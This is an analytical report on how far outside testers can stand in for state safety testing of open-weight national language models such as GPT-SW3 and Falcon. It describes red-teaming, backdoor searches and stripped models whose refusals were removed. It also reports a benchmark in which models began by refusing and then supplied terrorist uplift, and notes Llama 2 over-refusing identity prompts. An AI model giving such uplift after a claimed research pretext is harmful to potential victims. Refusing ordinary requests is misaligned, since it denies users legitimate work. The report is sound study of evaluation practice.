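# Independent scrutiny of open-weight national AI models as a substitute for state testing

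## What open release is said to replace

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and this lets it answer questions, translate and write code. Its weights, a file of millions or billions of numbers, store what it has learned. Anyone who has that file can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

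In recent years, governments have begun to fund their own language models. A national model is one that a state-funded or state-linked body builds, or that a government sponsors as the country's own. Examples are Falcon and K2 Think in the United Arab Emirates, Apertus in Switzerland and GPT-SW3 in Sweden, all of which have public weights.

A few governments, including the British and American, run institutes that test AI models for dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Many governments that have sponsored a model have no such institute. But anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so academics, companies and civil society groups might do the testing instead, at little cost to the state. Whether they can depends a good deal on what outsiders receive and on what a state tester would have done with the same model.

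### Why governments publish their models

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps a running count of "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States and China. In August 2026, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* listed 184 of them. Models made up 32 percent, and most of the others were data centres or computing programmes. To be counted, a project must have documented government support in money or in kind, an explicit national purpose, and a substantial investment, which CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) defines as at least $250,000 for a model with a published budget. CNAS set the threshold low to avoid excluding countries with little to spend. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists only about $560,000 in disclosed public money for the Swedish model.

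A national model's purpose may be security, economic growth, or the survival of a language that foreign companies serve badly. Unease about depending on American or Chinese firms often lies behind these aims. According to CNAS, most countries think of sovereignty over a model as the ability to run, modify and govern it at home, free of a foreign company's licence terms.

A government could have all that and keep its weights private, but few do. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), Pablo Chavez, who helped compile the index, reviewed its 50 language-model projects as of January 2026. Chavez counted 43 that had released their weights or announced that they would. Of these, 26 carry permissive licences, 11 attach conditions such as a ban on commercial use, and six had not yet been released. Only three of the 50 were clearly closed, one each in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam.

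Many national models are open partly because they are adapted from a foreign open-weight model and generally released under its licence. K2 Think, for example, builds on Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other developers argue publicly for openness. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the current Swiss model, describes language models as infrastructure and presents public institutions building in the open as the alternative to dependence on a few providers. Users also value being able to inspect models. In a Linux Foundation survey of organisations about sovereign AI, transparency and auditability ranked first among the benefits of open source, at 69 percent overall and 80 percent in Europe. None of this amounts to a plan for safety testing, but it means that the raw material for such testing is already public, mostly for other reasons.

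The models are also modest by the field's standards. About 40 percent of the model projects train from scratch, and all of these lag far behind the most capable systems, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Some two thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. A weaker model can presumably do less harm, which gives a government some excuse for leaving the testing to others. That excuse is weaker for a national model built on a stronger foreign one.

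### Three degrees of openness

The most closed form of release is hosted access, where the developer or a partner company runs the model and outsiders send it prompts through a chat window or a programming interface (API) and read the answers. A more open release gives outsiders the model's weights. A fully open release also includes the training data, code, recipes and intermediate versions.

Developers publish some parts of a model and only describe others, so a single label hides differences between models. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue backed by the Dutch Research Council, therefore rates each model on 14 criteria. They cover what is available (data, weights, code), how well the developer has documented it, and on what terms people may use it. The index's entries for the first Apertus and for GPT-SW3 (European Open Source AI Index, *GPT-SW3*, 2026) show how much two national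 models with public weights can differ on these criteria.

| | Apertus 1.0 (entry as of September 2025) | GPT-SW3 (entry as of April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, at many stages of training | Public |
| Training data | Published and documented | Sources and selection described in the model card |
| Training code | Published in several repositories | A general framework from Nvidia, itself public |
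| Hardware | Documented | No information found |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | AI Sweden's own, not an approved open-source licence |

For a tester, the row on training data probably matters most. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) breaks down about 1.2 terabytes of text by language and type, but the catalogue entry does not link to the text itself. Without it, a tester cannot directly check for contamination, which occurs when a model sees a test's questions during training. With Apertus, testers can search the data. James Landay of Stanford University had this sort of gap in mind in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), which calls for truly open-source models for science and society.

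The catalogue is itself outside scrutiny, and it is incomplete. It lists no preprint or hardware information for GPT-SW3, although Ekgren and colleagues published a paper in 2023 that specifies the 160 graphics processors they used. The Apertus entry, which dates from the month of release, also lists no preprint, though it links to the project's technical report under another heading. *Apertus* (2025), as the report is titled, has since come out as a preprint.

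Even the weights alone change what a tester can do. Given a prompt $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. A chat service draws one answer according to those probabilities and shows it. Suppose the model would comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who tries a hundred times has a probability of $0.9999^{100}$, or about 99 percent, of seeing only refusals, and may well conclude that the model is safe. Thousands of users will together make enough attempts to get the dangerous answer.

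A tester who holds $\theta$ can directly compute the probability of a given compliant opening, instead of sampling responses until one appears. They can also calculate which change to the prompt would raise that probability fastest, read the model's intermediate values, and change $\theta$ to see how the model's behavior changes. They know that the file stays the same between tests, whereas the provider of a model behind a chat window may have added a filter or hidden instructions, or replaced the model with a new version.

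Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort access into four levels. Black-box access covers only prompts and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as probabilities or the activity inside particular layers. De facto white-box access lets testers run any process on the model without getting a copy, and white-box access is full access. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, needs only black-box access. Searching for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, needs grey-box access because it uses gradients, which measure how outputs respond to small changes in the inputs or weights. Comparing a model's safety before and after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) needs somewhat more access, and tracing the circuits behind a particular behaviour needs more still.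 Tlaie and Farrell complain that current outside tests mostly amount to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe".

The paper is about closed commercial models, and much of it concerns how to give testers access without leaking the weights. Publishing the weights removes that problem. It also makes the fine-tuning test more urgent, because anyone who means harm can fine-tune the model too.

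### What a state tester does

State testing is evaluation of a model by a government body, or on its orders, as a public function. The tester first needs access to the model. Before the weights are public, the tester depends on the developer for access, which can range from a hosted version to a copy of the weights. After they are public, the tester can download them like anyone else.

The next step is a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, what they might do with it, and what skill and equipment they already have. This determines what the tests have to measure. Testers who worry about weapons look for uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from ordinary public sources. The test questions need to be harder if the threat model describes a trained chemist than if it describes an angry teenager.

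Specialists then write and run the tests. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and others are open-ended red-teaming. A state, unlike a university, can have people with security clearances work with secret material to find out whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct or merely sounds correct. The results go to the developer and to ministers, and part of them usually goes to the public.

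After testing, somebody may act on the findings. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department placed controls on the latest products of Anthropic, an American AI company, in early June 2026 because of their hacking capabilities, and has since removed the controls. In that case a trade ministry held the power to act, and a testing institute will often have to persuade such a body that its findings warrant a delay.

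This describes state testing at its fullest. A tester that depends on the developer's voluntary cooperation, or that starts work on a model late, will complete only some of it, and a fair comparison has to account for that.

### The substitution argument

Outside scrutiny is testing by academics, companies, civil society groups or individuals who did not build the model and have no state mandate. The argument for relying on them instead of the state starts with how many of them there could be. A state institute has a fixed staff and a list of priorities, whereas anyone with the skill and hardware can test a published model, and some will try things that no official would have listed. This matters because nobody knows in advance what to look for, and users have sometimes discovered new abilities in a model many months after its release.

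Outsiders also don't need anyone's permission to test a model whose weights are public. A developer that controls access can give it to people it likes, withdraw it, or limit what testers may publish. Apertus 1.5 has a gated download, but the gate only records that the user has accepted an acceptable use policy.

Open release also lets others repeat a test. If one group says that a model fails, another can check by running the same test on the same file. A state tester that relies on secret material cannot offer this, so the public has to take its word. Xu and colleagues go further for Apertus and say that readers can trace every claim in their report to something they have released.

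The last argument, about language, may be the most persuasive for national models. A British or American institute probably has few people who can judge an answer in Icelandic. Developers may also lack tests. Ekgren and colleagues wrote that no suitable benchmarks existed for generative models in the North Germanic languages, and compared their models by how well they predicted unseen text. Speakers of a language can write the missing tests if they have access to the model.

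Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) repeatedly compares open-weight models to open-source software, where strangers find and fix each other's mistakes. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. The companies and researchers who favour openness have mostly been arguing about industry, science and regulation that might penalise open models. A government without a tester can move from "outsiders can test this" to "the state need not" by default, if it publishes a model and does nothing more.

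In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) respond to the many-testers argument and concede a fair amount of it. They divide a model's faults into two kinds. Discrete bugs, such as a data leak or a broken login, are easy to fix once found. Extra testers help find them, but a developer can recruit testers by offering rewards. Complex safety problems are harder, and they emerge unpredictably, often only after someone has modified the weights. For these problems, Seger and colleagues grant that open release gives testers the access they need.

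They dispute that only open release can give it. A developer can release larger and larger versions of a model in stages, each behind an API, and watch how people misuse one before offering the next. It can give chosen auditors privileged access, either through a gated download for named recipients or through a research API that allows fine-tuning. It can also assemble a pool of professional red-teamers, or pay the public for reports of unsafe behaviour. They argue that these methods give society much of the benefit without publishing the weights, which nobody can recall afterwards.

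The alternatives have weaknesses, several of which Seger and colleagues point out themselves. Staged release delays the developer while competitors take its customers. A gated copy can leak. OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, but few contained anything its own red teams had not already noticed. The most serious weakness is that a developer free to choose its auditor may choose a friendly one. Seger and colleagues propose that governments consider making audits mandatory for large and potentially dangerous models, and they name government departments among the possible auditors. The reply therefore relies on the state to secure independent audits, but for many national models no state tester exists.

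The objection also concerns highly capable systems, which Seger and colleagues thought were "likely to be developed in the near future". They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. The best open-weight models have since improved considerably. In July 2026 the British institute estimated that they trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Hedlin (2026) cites this estimate in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, which calls for safer open models. Most national models are far less capable, so releasing them openly carries less risk and the objection applies to them with less force.

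Later critics have mostly developed the point about software. Community review usually does make open-source software more secure, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, but open weights let users remove a model's safeguards with minimal effort. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with the degree of openness based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This is close to what Seger and colleagues wanted, but someone still has to do the assessment. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) raises the same difficulty, warning that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements may be wrong, and that an open model that passes "a badly drawn line" spreads across the world. Tlaie and Farrell offer a compromise that might suit a small country, in which national safety institutes would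 accredit outside evaluators so that they don't have to do every test themselves.

China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, seems unwilling to leave testing to outsiders. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging scheme in which basic models are released openly, frontier models face a security review and the most sensitive models are kept in China. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, reads the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. If he is right,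 foreign testers could again be limited to querying some Chinese models without access to their weights, and governments that build on Chinese models could lose a supplier.

### Five measures

Five measures allow a comparison between what outsiders did for a given model and what a state tester might have done.

Coverage of dangers is the range of serious harms that anyone tested for, from cyberattacks to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. It also depends on the kind of test. Counting how often a model refuses forbidden requests measures its guardrails, the training or filters that make it refuse. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the model could give real help with grave harm if it did answer. The capability result is more useful for open-weight models because users can remove the guardrails.

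Timing is the number of days between the public release of the weights and the publication of the finding. A finding that arrives before release can still prevent it, but even one that arrives a week later can do little except warn people.

This report rates depth of access on Tlaie and Farrell's scale, based on the access testers used. A team that downloads the weights but only types prompts has run a black-box test, even if it could have done more.

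Expertise and independence should be considered together because testers who have one often lack the other. The people who know most about nerve agents or network intrusion often work for governments or AI companies. Experts invited by a developer depend on it for access and perhaps for a fee. An unaffiliated member of the public has no such ties but may be unable to tell a working recipe from a plausible one. Readers of any test therefore need to know who chose the testers, who paid them, and whether they could have published unfavorable results.

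Power to bring about a change is the likelihood that a finding leads somebody to delay a release, repair the model or withdraw it. States can, at least in principle, compel a developer to do these things, whereas outsiders can publish their findings but depend on the developer to read them and act.

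## GPT-SW3 and the invited testers of 2023

In January 2023, GPT-SW3's developers began giving the weights of Sweden's national model to approved applicants, and on 16 November 2023 they let anyone download them. The invited testers therefore had access to the model while its developers could still decide not to publish it, an advantage outside testers usually lack.

### A model for the North Germanic languages

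AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built GPT-SW3 with the research institute RISE and with WASP WARA Media and Language, part of a large Swedish research programme. They trained it on a supercomputer at Linköping University, and Vinnova, the government's innovation agency, provided grants. In 2022, Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues had described an earlier version in *Lessons Learned from GPT-SW3*, with 3.5 billion weights and trained on 100 gigabytes of Swedish text.

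The second generation came in six sizes, from 126 million to 40 billion weights. There was too little Swedish text to train models of that size, so the developers added text in related languages. The training data came to about 320 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Swedish made up 35 percent, English 23, Norwegian 17, Danish 15 and Icelandic 3, and the rest was computer code. The Swedish sources included Flashback, a discussion forum with very permissive rules and a good deal of hate speech.

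The developers' measure of how well each model predicted unseen text was its perplexity per character:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_c(X)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(T_i\mid T_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $X$ is a text of $c$ characters, which the model's tokenizer splits into the tokens $T_1,\dots,T_t$. A lower score is better. The largest GPT-SW3 scored 1.92 in Swedish, which means that its uncertainty at each character was about the same as in a choice between 1.92 equally likely characters. Falcon 40B, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 2.02 in Swedish but did better than GPT-SW3 in English. Ekgren and colleagues also ran English benchmarks on reasoning and general knowledge. Their published evaluation includes no test of harmful output.

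### Access by application

Daniel Gillblad of AI Sweden announced the restricted release on 23 January 2023. Gillblad (2023) explained in *GPT-SW3 Pre-release* that people might use the models to write hateful, offensive or misleading text, and that the models might have absorbed sensitive information and biases from their training data. He thought that only further research and experiments on real problems would show how to reduce these risks, so AI Sweden would share the models with applicants who promised to avoid harmful uses and to report what they learned.

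Applicants had to belong to what the developers called the Nordic NLP ecosystem (organisations and individuals working on language technology in the region) and want the models for research. AI Sweden reviewed the applications manually. Successful applicants accepted a slightly modified version of the BigScience Responsible AI License, which restricts how people may use a model, then logged in to a private repository and downloaded the weights. This was white-box access on Tlaie and Farrell's scale, but after the download AI Sweden could no longer see what testers did with the weights and had to rely on the licence.

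AI Sweden used the model card, the document accompanying the weights, to ask testers to help validate the models and say what worked well and what did not. AI Sweden also warned there that the models could produce stereotypes, hateful or violent language, sexual content and false statements. Neither that list of limitations nor Gillblad's announcement mentions weapons or cyberattacks. Most of the testers knew about language, unlike the security specialists who got early access to Apertus 1.5 three years later.

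Little of the testers' feedback is on record. According to Ekgren and colleagues, the restricted phase lasted about six months and "showed no significant flaws or adversarial effects", though the two public announcements are nearly ten months apart. In *Open release of GPT-SW3*, Sahlgren (2023) gave users' feedback as the reason for opening the model to everyone, but did not publish it. Two anonymous comments appear in Sahlgren's slide deck *Building GPT-SW3*. One participant called the democratisation of language models "a true before-after moment". The other encouraged the team to keep going, because government bodies and companies with valuable information would need models they could run themselves.

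Neither comment describes a test. Testers and developers may have shared more in private, or on the Discord server where Nordic developers discussed the model. But the announcements do not give the number of testers or describe what they tried, so "no significant flaws" could mean that they searched hard and found nothing, or that hardly anyone searched.

The developers' view of risk gave them little reason to ask for more scrutiny. Ekgren and colleagues call the debate about apocalyptic risks from language models "poorly nuanced and greatly exaggerated". They worry more that a few companies will accumulate power and capital, and that people will expect too much of models they cannot examine. They argue that open development counters both problems, and that regulators and funders should support open models for small languages rather than hinder them. They describe the two-step release as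 a compromise between openness and caution. The November 2023 licence, a modified Apache 2.0, dropped the research-only restriction and allowed anyone to alter, redistribute and sell the models.

### Testing for usefulness

A separate project applied GPT-SW3 in Swedish organisations. It ran from September 2022 to September 2024 with about 6.1 million kronor from Vinnova. Under the plan in AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 validation project*, AI Sweden and RISE would build an API and a simple web interface. Partners from government, industry and universities would use the model to summarise or categorise their own texts, extract information from them or write new ones.

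Project members reported in their summary for Vinnova that several partners had found possible uses for the model. Partners had also run into legal obstacles and technical constraints, and found that it performed worse than other models. Some complained of poor coordination.

The Swedish state paid for tests of its national model, and public bodies took part, but as prospective users who wanted to know whether the model could save them work. The project ended ten months after the open release, too late for its final results to affect the decision to release the model.

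### What outsiders found later

The most detailed outside study of the model's harms appeared on 16 August 2024, 274 days after the open release. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) compared short Swedish texts written by GPT-SW3 with English texts from Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. They used the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-SW3 that AI Sweden had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It wrote 8,058 Swedish texts from prompts that each combined one of 51 situations, such as going shopping, with a description of a person, such as "a Muslim woman" or "a trans Christian". Another 2,700 texts, on conflict, losing and mental illness, featured black, white or Arab main characters.

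The researchers used a statistical method to find the 25 texts most strongly associated with each gender, then read them closely. Nine of the 25 texts about women described them as scared, often of the dark or of being alone. Eleven of the 25 about men mentioned their jobs. Among the texts about race, the researchers looked at violent stories, leaving out those that explicitly gave both parties the same race. Black main characters were the attacker in 86 percent of their stories, Arab main characters in 69 percent and white main characters in 65 percent. When a white character was involved in violence, the story identified the opponent as black 64 percent of the time. Devinney and colleagues thought this looked more American than Swedish, and suggested that the English training data might explain it. Racial slurs also appeared, including the n-word in 12 texts.

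The samples are fairly small, and the researchers call their method for studying race crude. Their comparison with Llama 2 is probably more important for safety. Llama 2 refused 55 percent of the prompts that specified an identity, and the researchers regard these refusals as a harm in themselves because they treat some people as unfit to mention. GPT-SW3 had no comparable safety feature. It refused now and then, once on the grounds that nonbinary people "are not real", but it readily generated text about race. Someone who wanted harmful text would seldom have needed a jailbreak, so the remaining question was how capable the model was.

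AI Sweden had added instruction-tuned models to the restricted release in April 2023, so the invited testers could have found much of this earlier, and perhaps some did. AI Sweden had already warned of stereotypes and hateful language in the model card, and may not have counted more examples as a significant flaw.

In *SweSAT-1.0*, Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues (2025) tested the capability of GPT-SW3 and other models with 867 multiple-choice questions from the Swedish university entrance test. The results were published in March 2025, more than 15 months after GPT-SW3's open release. The 20-billion-weight GPT-SW3 averaged 22.7 percent over six sections, slightly below the 23.3 percent or so expected from random guessing, given that two sections offer five options per question and four offer four. Meta's Llama 3, with only 8 billion weights, scored 43.2 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored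 71.8 percent.

GPT-SW3 failed partly because it followed instructions poorly. The models had to answer with a single letter, and GPT-SW3 tended to repeat the same letters whatever the question. Kurfalı and colleagues also did not test the 40-billion-parameter version. Still, a model that does no better than chance on vocabulary and reading comprehension is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to make a weapon. This evidence is indirect, because the test was designed for another purpose, but it is the best public evidence that the open release carried little risk of grave harm.

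No dangerous-capability evaluation of GPT-SW3 by outsiders or a Swedish authority is publicly known, though an authority may have run one without publishing the results. The published studies also left out some obvious questions. For example, AI Sweden fine-tuned the model partly on data from FASS, the Swedish reference work on medicines, but neither Devinney and colleagues nor Kurfalı and colleagues checked whether the model gave dangerous advice about drugs.

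A shortage of Swedish tests explains only some of this. *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022), published two months before the restricted release, scored the output of nine Nordic models for toxicity. The Swedish version of its scoring tool was too lenient and missed "the women worked as slaves", which the tool flagged in English. A student thesis, *Keeping tabs on GPT-SWE*, tested filters for the toxic text that an earlier Swedish model produced. Testers in 2023 thus had imperfect methods for finding offensive language. They would have needed different specialists to test for risks related to weapons or hacking.

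### Testers with ties to the developers

Other researchers who tested Swedish models had already turned to newer ones. In *Encoder vs Decoder*, Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) extended ScandEval, a benchmark for the Nordic languages, to models that generate text. The benchmark covers four tasks: finding names in a text, judging whether a text is positive or negative, spotting ungrammatical sentences and answering questions about a passage. They ran each model on each test ten times with different examples, and its overall score reflects how many standard deviations it trails the best model. The paper prints an extract from a longer Swedish ranking online. AI Sweden's adaptation of Llama 3 tops the extract, ahead of GPT-4, and GPT-SW3 does not appear in it.

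Kunz (2025), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*, tested the same adaptation of Llama 3 with 1,293 questions about Swedish public figures and sports events. When asked in Swedish, the adapted model correctly answered 134 questions that the original had missed, but missed 92 that the original had answered correctly. These results are useful to anyone adapting a model to a small language, but again have no bearing on whether the model is dangerous.

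All four groups had some connection with GPT-SW3's developers.

| Study | Time after open release | Model from AI Sweden | Connection with the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | 7 months | Llama 3 adaptation, in the printed ranking | Funding from TrustLLM, an EU project that includes AI Sweden |
| Devinney and colleagues | 9 months | GPT-SW3 | Computing hardware from WASP WARA |
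| Kurfalı and colleagues | 15 months | GPT-SW3 and Llama 3 adaptation | Employed by RISE; two also co-wrote the GPT-SW3 paper |
| Kunz | 23 months | Llama 3 adaptation | Funding from TrustLLM |

These connections do not seem to have softened the results, several of which are unflattering. But they suggest that few people in a small country have both the skill and the hardware for such work, and that those who do often share funders and colleagues with the people whose models they test. As the argument for outside scrutiny predicts, Swedish speakers were well placed to write tests that foreign institutes could not, but the testers came from the same small community that had built the model.

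### After GPT-SW3

By the time the bias study appeared, AI Sweden had little reason to repair the model. Sahlgren had described the open release as the end of the development phase. AI Sweden states on its project page that GPT-SW3 "is not a product" and that it lacks the resources to support the model. It refers users to the developer communities on Discord and Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights. The invited testers of 2023 could have changed the model or delayed its release, but the researchers who published their findings later could mainly inform its users and the builders of the next models.

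Those models come mostly from European projects. AI Sweden's *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* (2025) lists several. The most ambitious is OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 organisations are building open models for all the official languages of the European Union. The project gained access to several supercomputers in December 2025. AI Sweden also works on TrustLLM, for the Germanic languages, and on EuroLinguaGPT with the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS.

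In OpenEuroLLM, AI Sweden coordinates fine-tuning and post-training, the stages when developers usually add the guardrails that GPT-SW3 lacked. Sahlgren now argues that for some uses, people need to know what data a model was trained on and how it was trained, in addition to running it on their own servers. AI Sweden had no plans to distribute GPT-SW3's training data to outsiders.

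## Falcon, from leaderboard rank to counter-terrorism test

On 25 May 2023, while AI Sweden was still vetting applicants for GPT-SW3, Abu Dhabi's government announced the open release of Falcon 40B for research and commercial use. Its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), is a research centre within the government's Advanced Technology Research Council. According to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023), TII trained the model on one trillion tokens, about three times as many as AI Sweden had for GPT-SW3.

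Four days later, TII announced that an independent party had verified the model. It was referring to Falcon 40B's first place in a public ranking of models by ability. More than three years later, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, published a test of whether a Falcon model would help someone plan an attack.

### From Falcon 40B to Falcon-Emirati

TII has added to the Falcon family every year since 2023.

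| Released | Model | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B | 40 billion weights; also a 7-billion version, and chat versions of both |
| 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180 billion weights, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2 | 11 billion weights; one version also interprets images |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | Four sizes that run on a laptop or a single graphics processor |
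| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 and Falcon Arabic | A new design for everyday devices; an Arabic model |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1R 7B and Falcon-H1 Arabic | A reasoning model; Arabic models with 3, 7 and 34 billion weights |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion weights, for the Emirati dialect |

After Falcon 180B, TII concentrated on smaller models and then increasingly on Arabic. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced the newest language model on 6 October 2026. At least one recent model has reached the general public. TAMM, the Emirati app for public services, uses Falcon H1, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Falcon H1 Tops Counterpoint’s Sovereign AI index*.

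Falcon's licence terms have varied. *Falcon Ascends* recounts that TII at first wanted a 10 percent fee from anyone whose commercial use of Falcon earned more than $1 million, but soon dropped it. TII then moved Falcon 40B to the standard Apache 2.0 licence. Several later models carry an acceptable use policy, and companies need a separate agreement to sell shared access to Falcon 180B as a service. As with GPT-SW3, the developer can hardly enforce such terms once someone has downloaded the model.

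### The leaderboard as verification

TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) announced that Falcon 40B had taken first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, ahead of a Meta model with 65 billion weights. Hugging Face ran the leaderboard, and TII called the company "the world's definitive independent verifier of AI models". The Abu Dhabi Media Office later wrote that Falcon 2 (2024) had drawn level with Google's Gemma 7B at the top of its class, scoring 64.28 to Gemma's 64.29, "as independently verified by Hugging Face". TII uses the same phrase for Falcon Mamba 7B (2024), and its *Falcon 3* claims first place on a "global third-party LLM leaderboard".

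The claim has some merit. Hugging Face ran the tests itself on published weights, using the same code for every model, so TII could not choose the questions or report only its best results. The results also came quickly. Falcon 40B had a rank within days and Falcon 3 at launch, while the first detailed outside study of GPT-SW3's harms took nine months. Outsiders can evidently test a national model very fast when the test is automatic and already exists.

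However, the tests all measured ability. GCC AI Research's *UAE’s Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* lists the four the leaderboard used in 2023. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge contains school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the one plausible continuation of an everyday scene from several options. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to virology, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

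For most of these questions the model did not write an answer at all. The software took a question $q$ with possible answers $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and selected the answer to which the weights $\theta$ gave the highest probability, sometimes with an adjustment for length:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a_i}\,\log p_\theta(a_i\mid q)$$

A model's score on a test was the percentage of questions for which $\hat a$ was correct, and the leaderboard ranked models by their average score across the tests.

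A model cannot refuse to answer under this procedure, so one with careful guardrails can get the same score as one with none. A high score on MMLU partly reflects knowledge of chemistry, virology and computer security, subjects an attacker might want help with. Other things being equal, the top model on the leaderboard is therefore more dangerous than the bottom one. Hugging Face later switched to harder tests, but these did not cover misuse either. TII's comparison table for Falcon 3, reproduced in The Decoder's *Abu Dhabi's TII releases Falcon 3*, lists six tests, on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

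The ranks are also imprecise. A score of 64 percent on 10,000 questions has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the 0.01-point gap between Falcon 2 and Gemma doesn't show which is better. Scores could also be inflated if the models were trained on the test questions, which is hard to check without the training data. TII published RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, but NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct* lists the training data of one Falcon 3 model as not publicly available.

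TII did not present these ranks as proof that its models were safe, but a reader who does not know the tests could easily take "independently verified" to include safety. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TII’s Latest Falcon-H1 Tops the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard*, TII again reported a first place in January 2026, this time for Falcon-H1 Arabic on a different leaderboard, which tests Arabic understanding and reasoning.

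### An assessment from a company that sold assessments

Robust Intelligence, which tested AI systems for businesses, looked for a wider range of faults than any leaderboard covered. It assessed Falcon-7B-Instruct and then Falcon-40B-Instruct, the chat versions of TII's first open models. These were a sensible choice because they were the versions people would talk to. *Generative AI Risk Assessment*, the page announcing the second report, advertises a full methodology for finding security, ethical and operational vulnerabilities, as well as a report card with recommendations, an adoption checklist and advice on deployment.

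The report also advertised Robust Intelligence's services. The company addressed it to people building with Falcon, presented the results in the standard format of its commercial assessments, and invited readers to get in touch about reducing their own risks. The announcement describes the report's contents but gives no findings.

A company that sells risk assessments benefits if readers find the risks worrying, though a rival could expose any exaggeration by testing the public weights. Which risks the company chooses to test probably matters more than whether it exaggerates them. A business that wants to adopt a chatbot worries about leaked customer data or offensive replies. Few businesses will pay to test whether the model could help someone plan an attack, because the danger is to other people.

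### The counter-terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, did test for it. It paid for its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark itself and launched it at the United Nations in New York on 1 July 2026. The organisation's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) argues that government reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. If so, specialists outside government noticed a danger that state testers had largely overlooked, as the argument for outside scrutiny predicts.

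The organisation has its own interests. It wants developers to build its list of misuse types into their testing, and its director, Adam Hadley, also runs an AI company. But it did not depend on TII for access to Falcon.

The testers drew up a list of 152 ways in which terrorists could misuse AI (151 in the press release) and used 26 of them in this pilot. They chose 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight, from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the open-weight models were stripped models, which third parties had altered to stop them refusing requests and then posted online.

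Each prompt was a single question in English. The testers never asked a follow-up question, tried again after a refusal or used a jailbreak. They used three framings, in which the user openly intended harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

To measure uplift, the testers ran automated web searches for the same information to collect what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, then graded how much the model's answer added. For CBRNE weapons, they also considered whether the answer was accurate, since a wrong recipe gives no uplift. This goes further than counting refusals, but a non-profit presumably has to judge accuracy from open sources, which is harder for some weapons than for others.

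The pilot produced nearly 2,500 responses. The models fully refused in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they began by refusing but then supplied the content, which a crude count could easily record as a successful refusal. About a third of all responses, and therefore most of those that were not full refusals, would have given an attacker usable uplift. Excluding the two stripped models would raise the full-refusal rate only to about 61 percent, assuming that every model received the same number of prompts.

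Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user admitted to a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was identical. The higher figure is probably the better guide to what a real attacker would get, because a terrorist has every reason to lie and the model cannot check the claim. There is still a case for a model that helps researchers.

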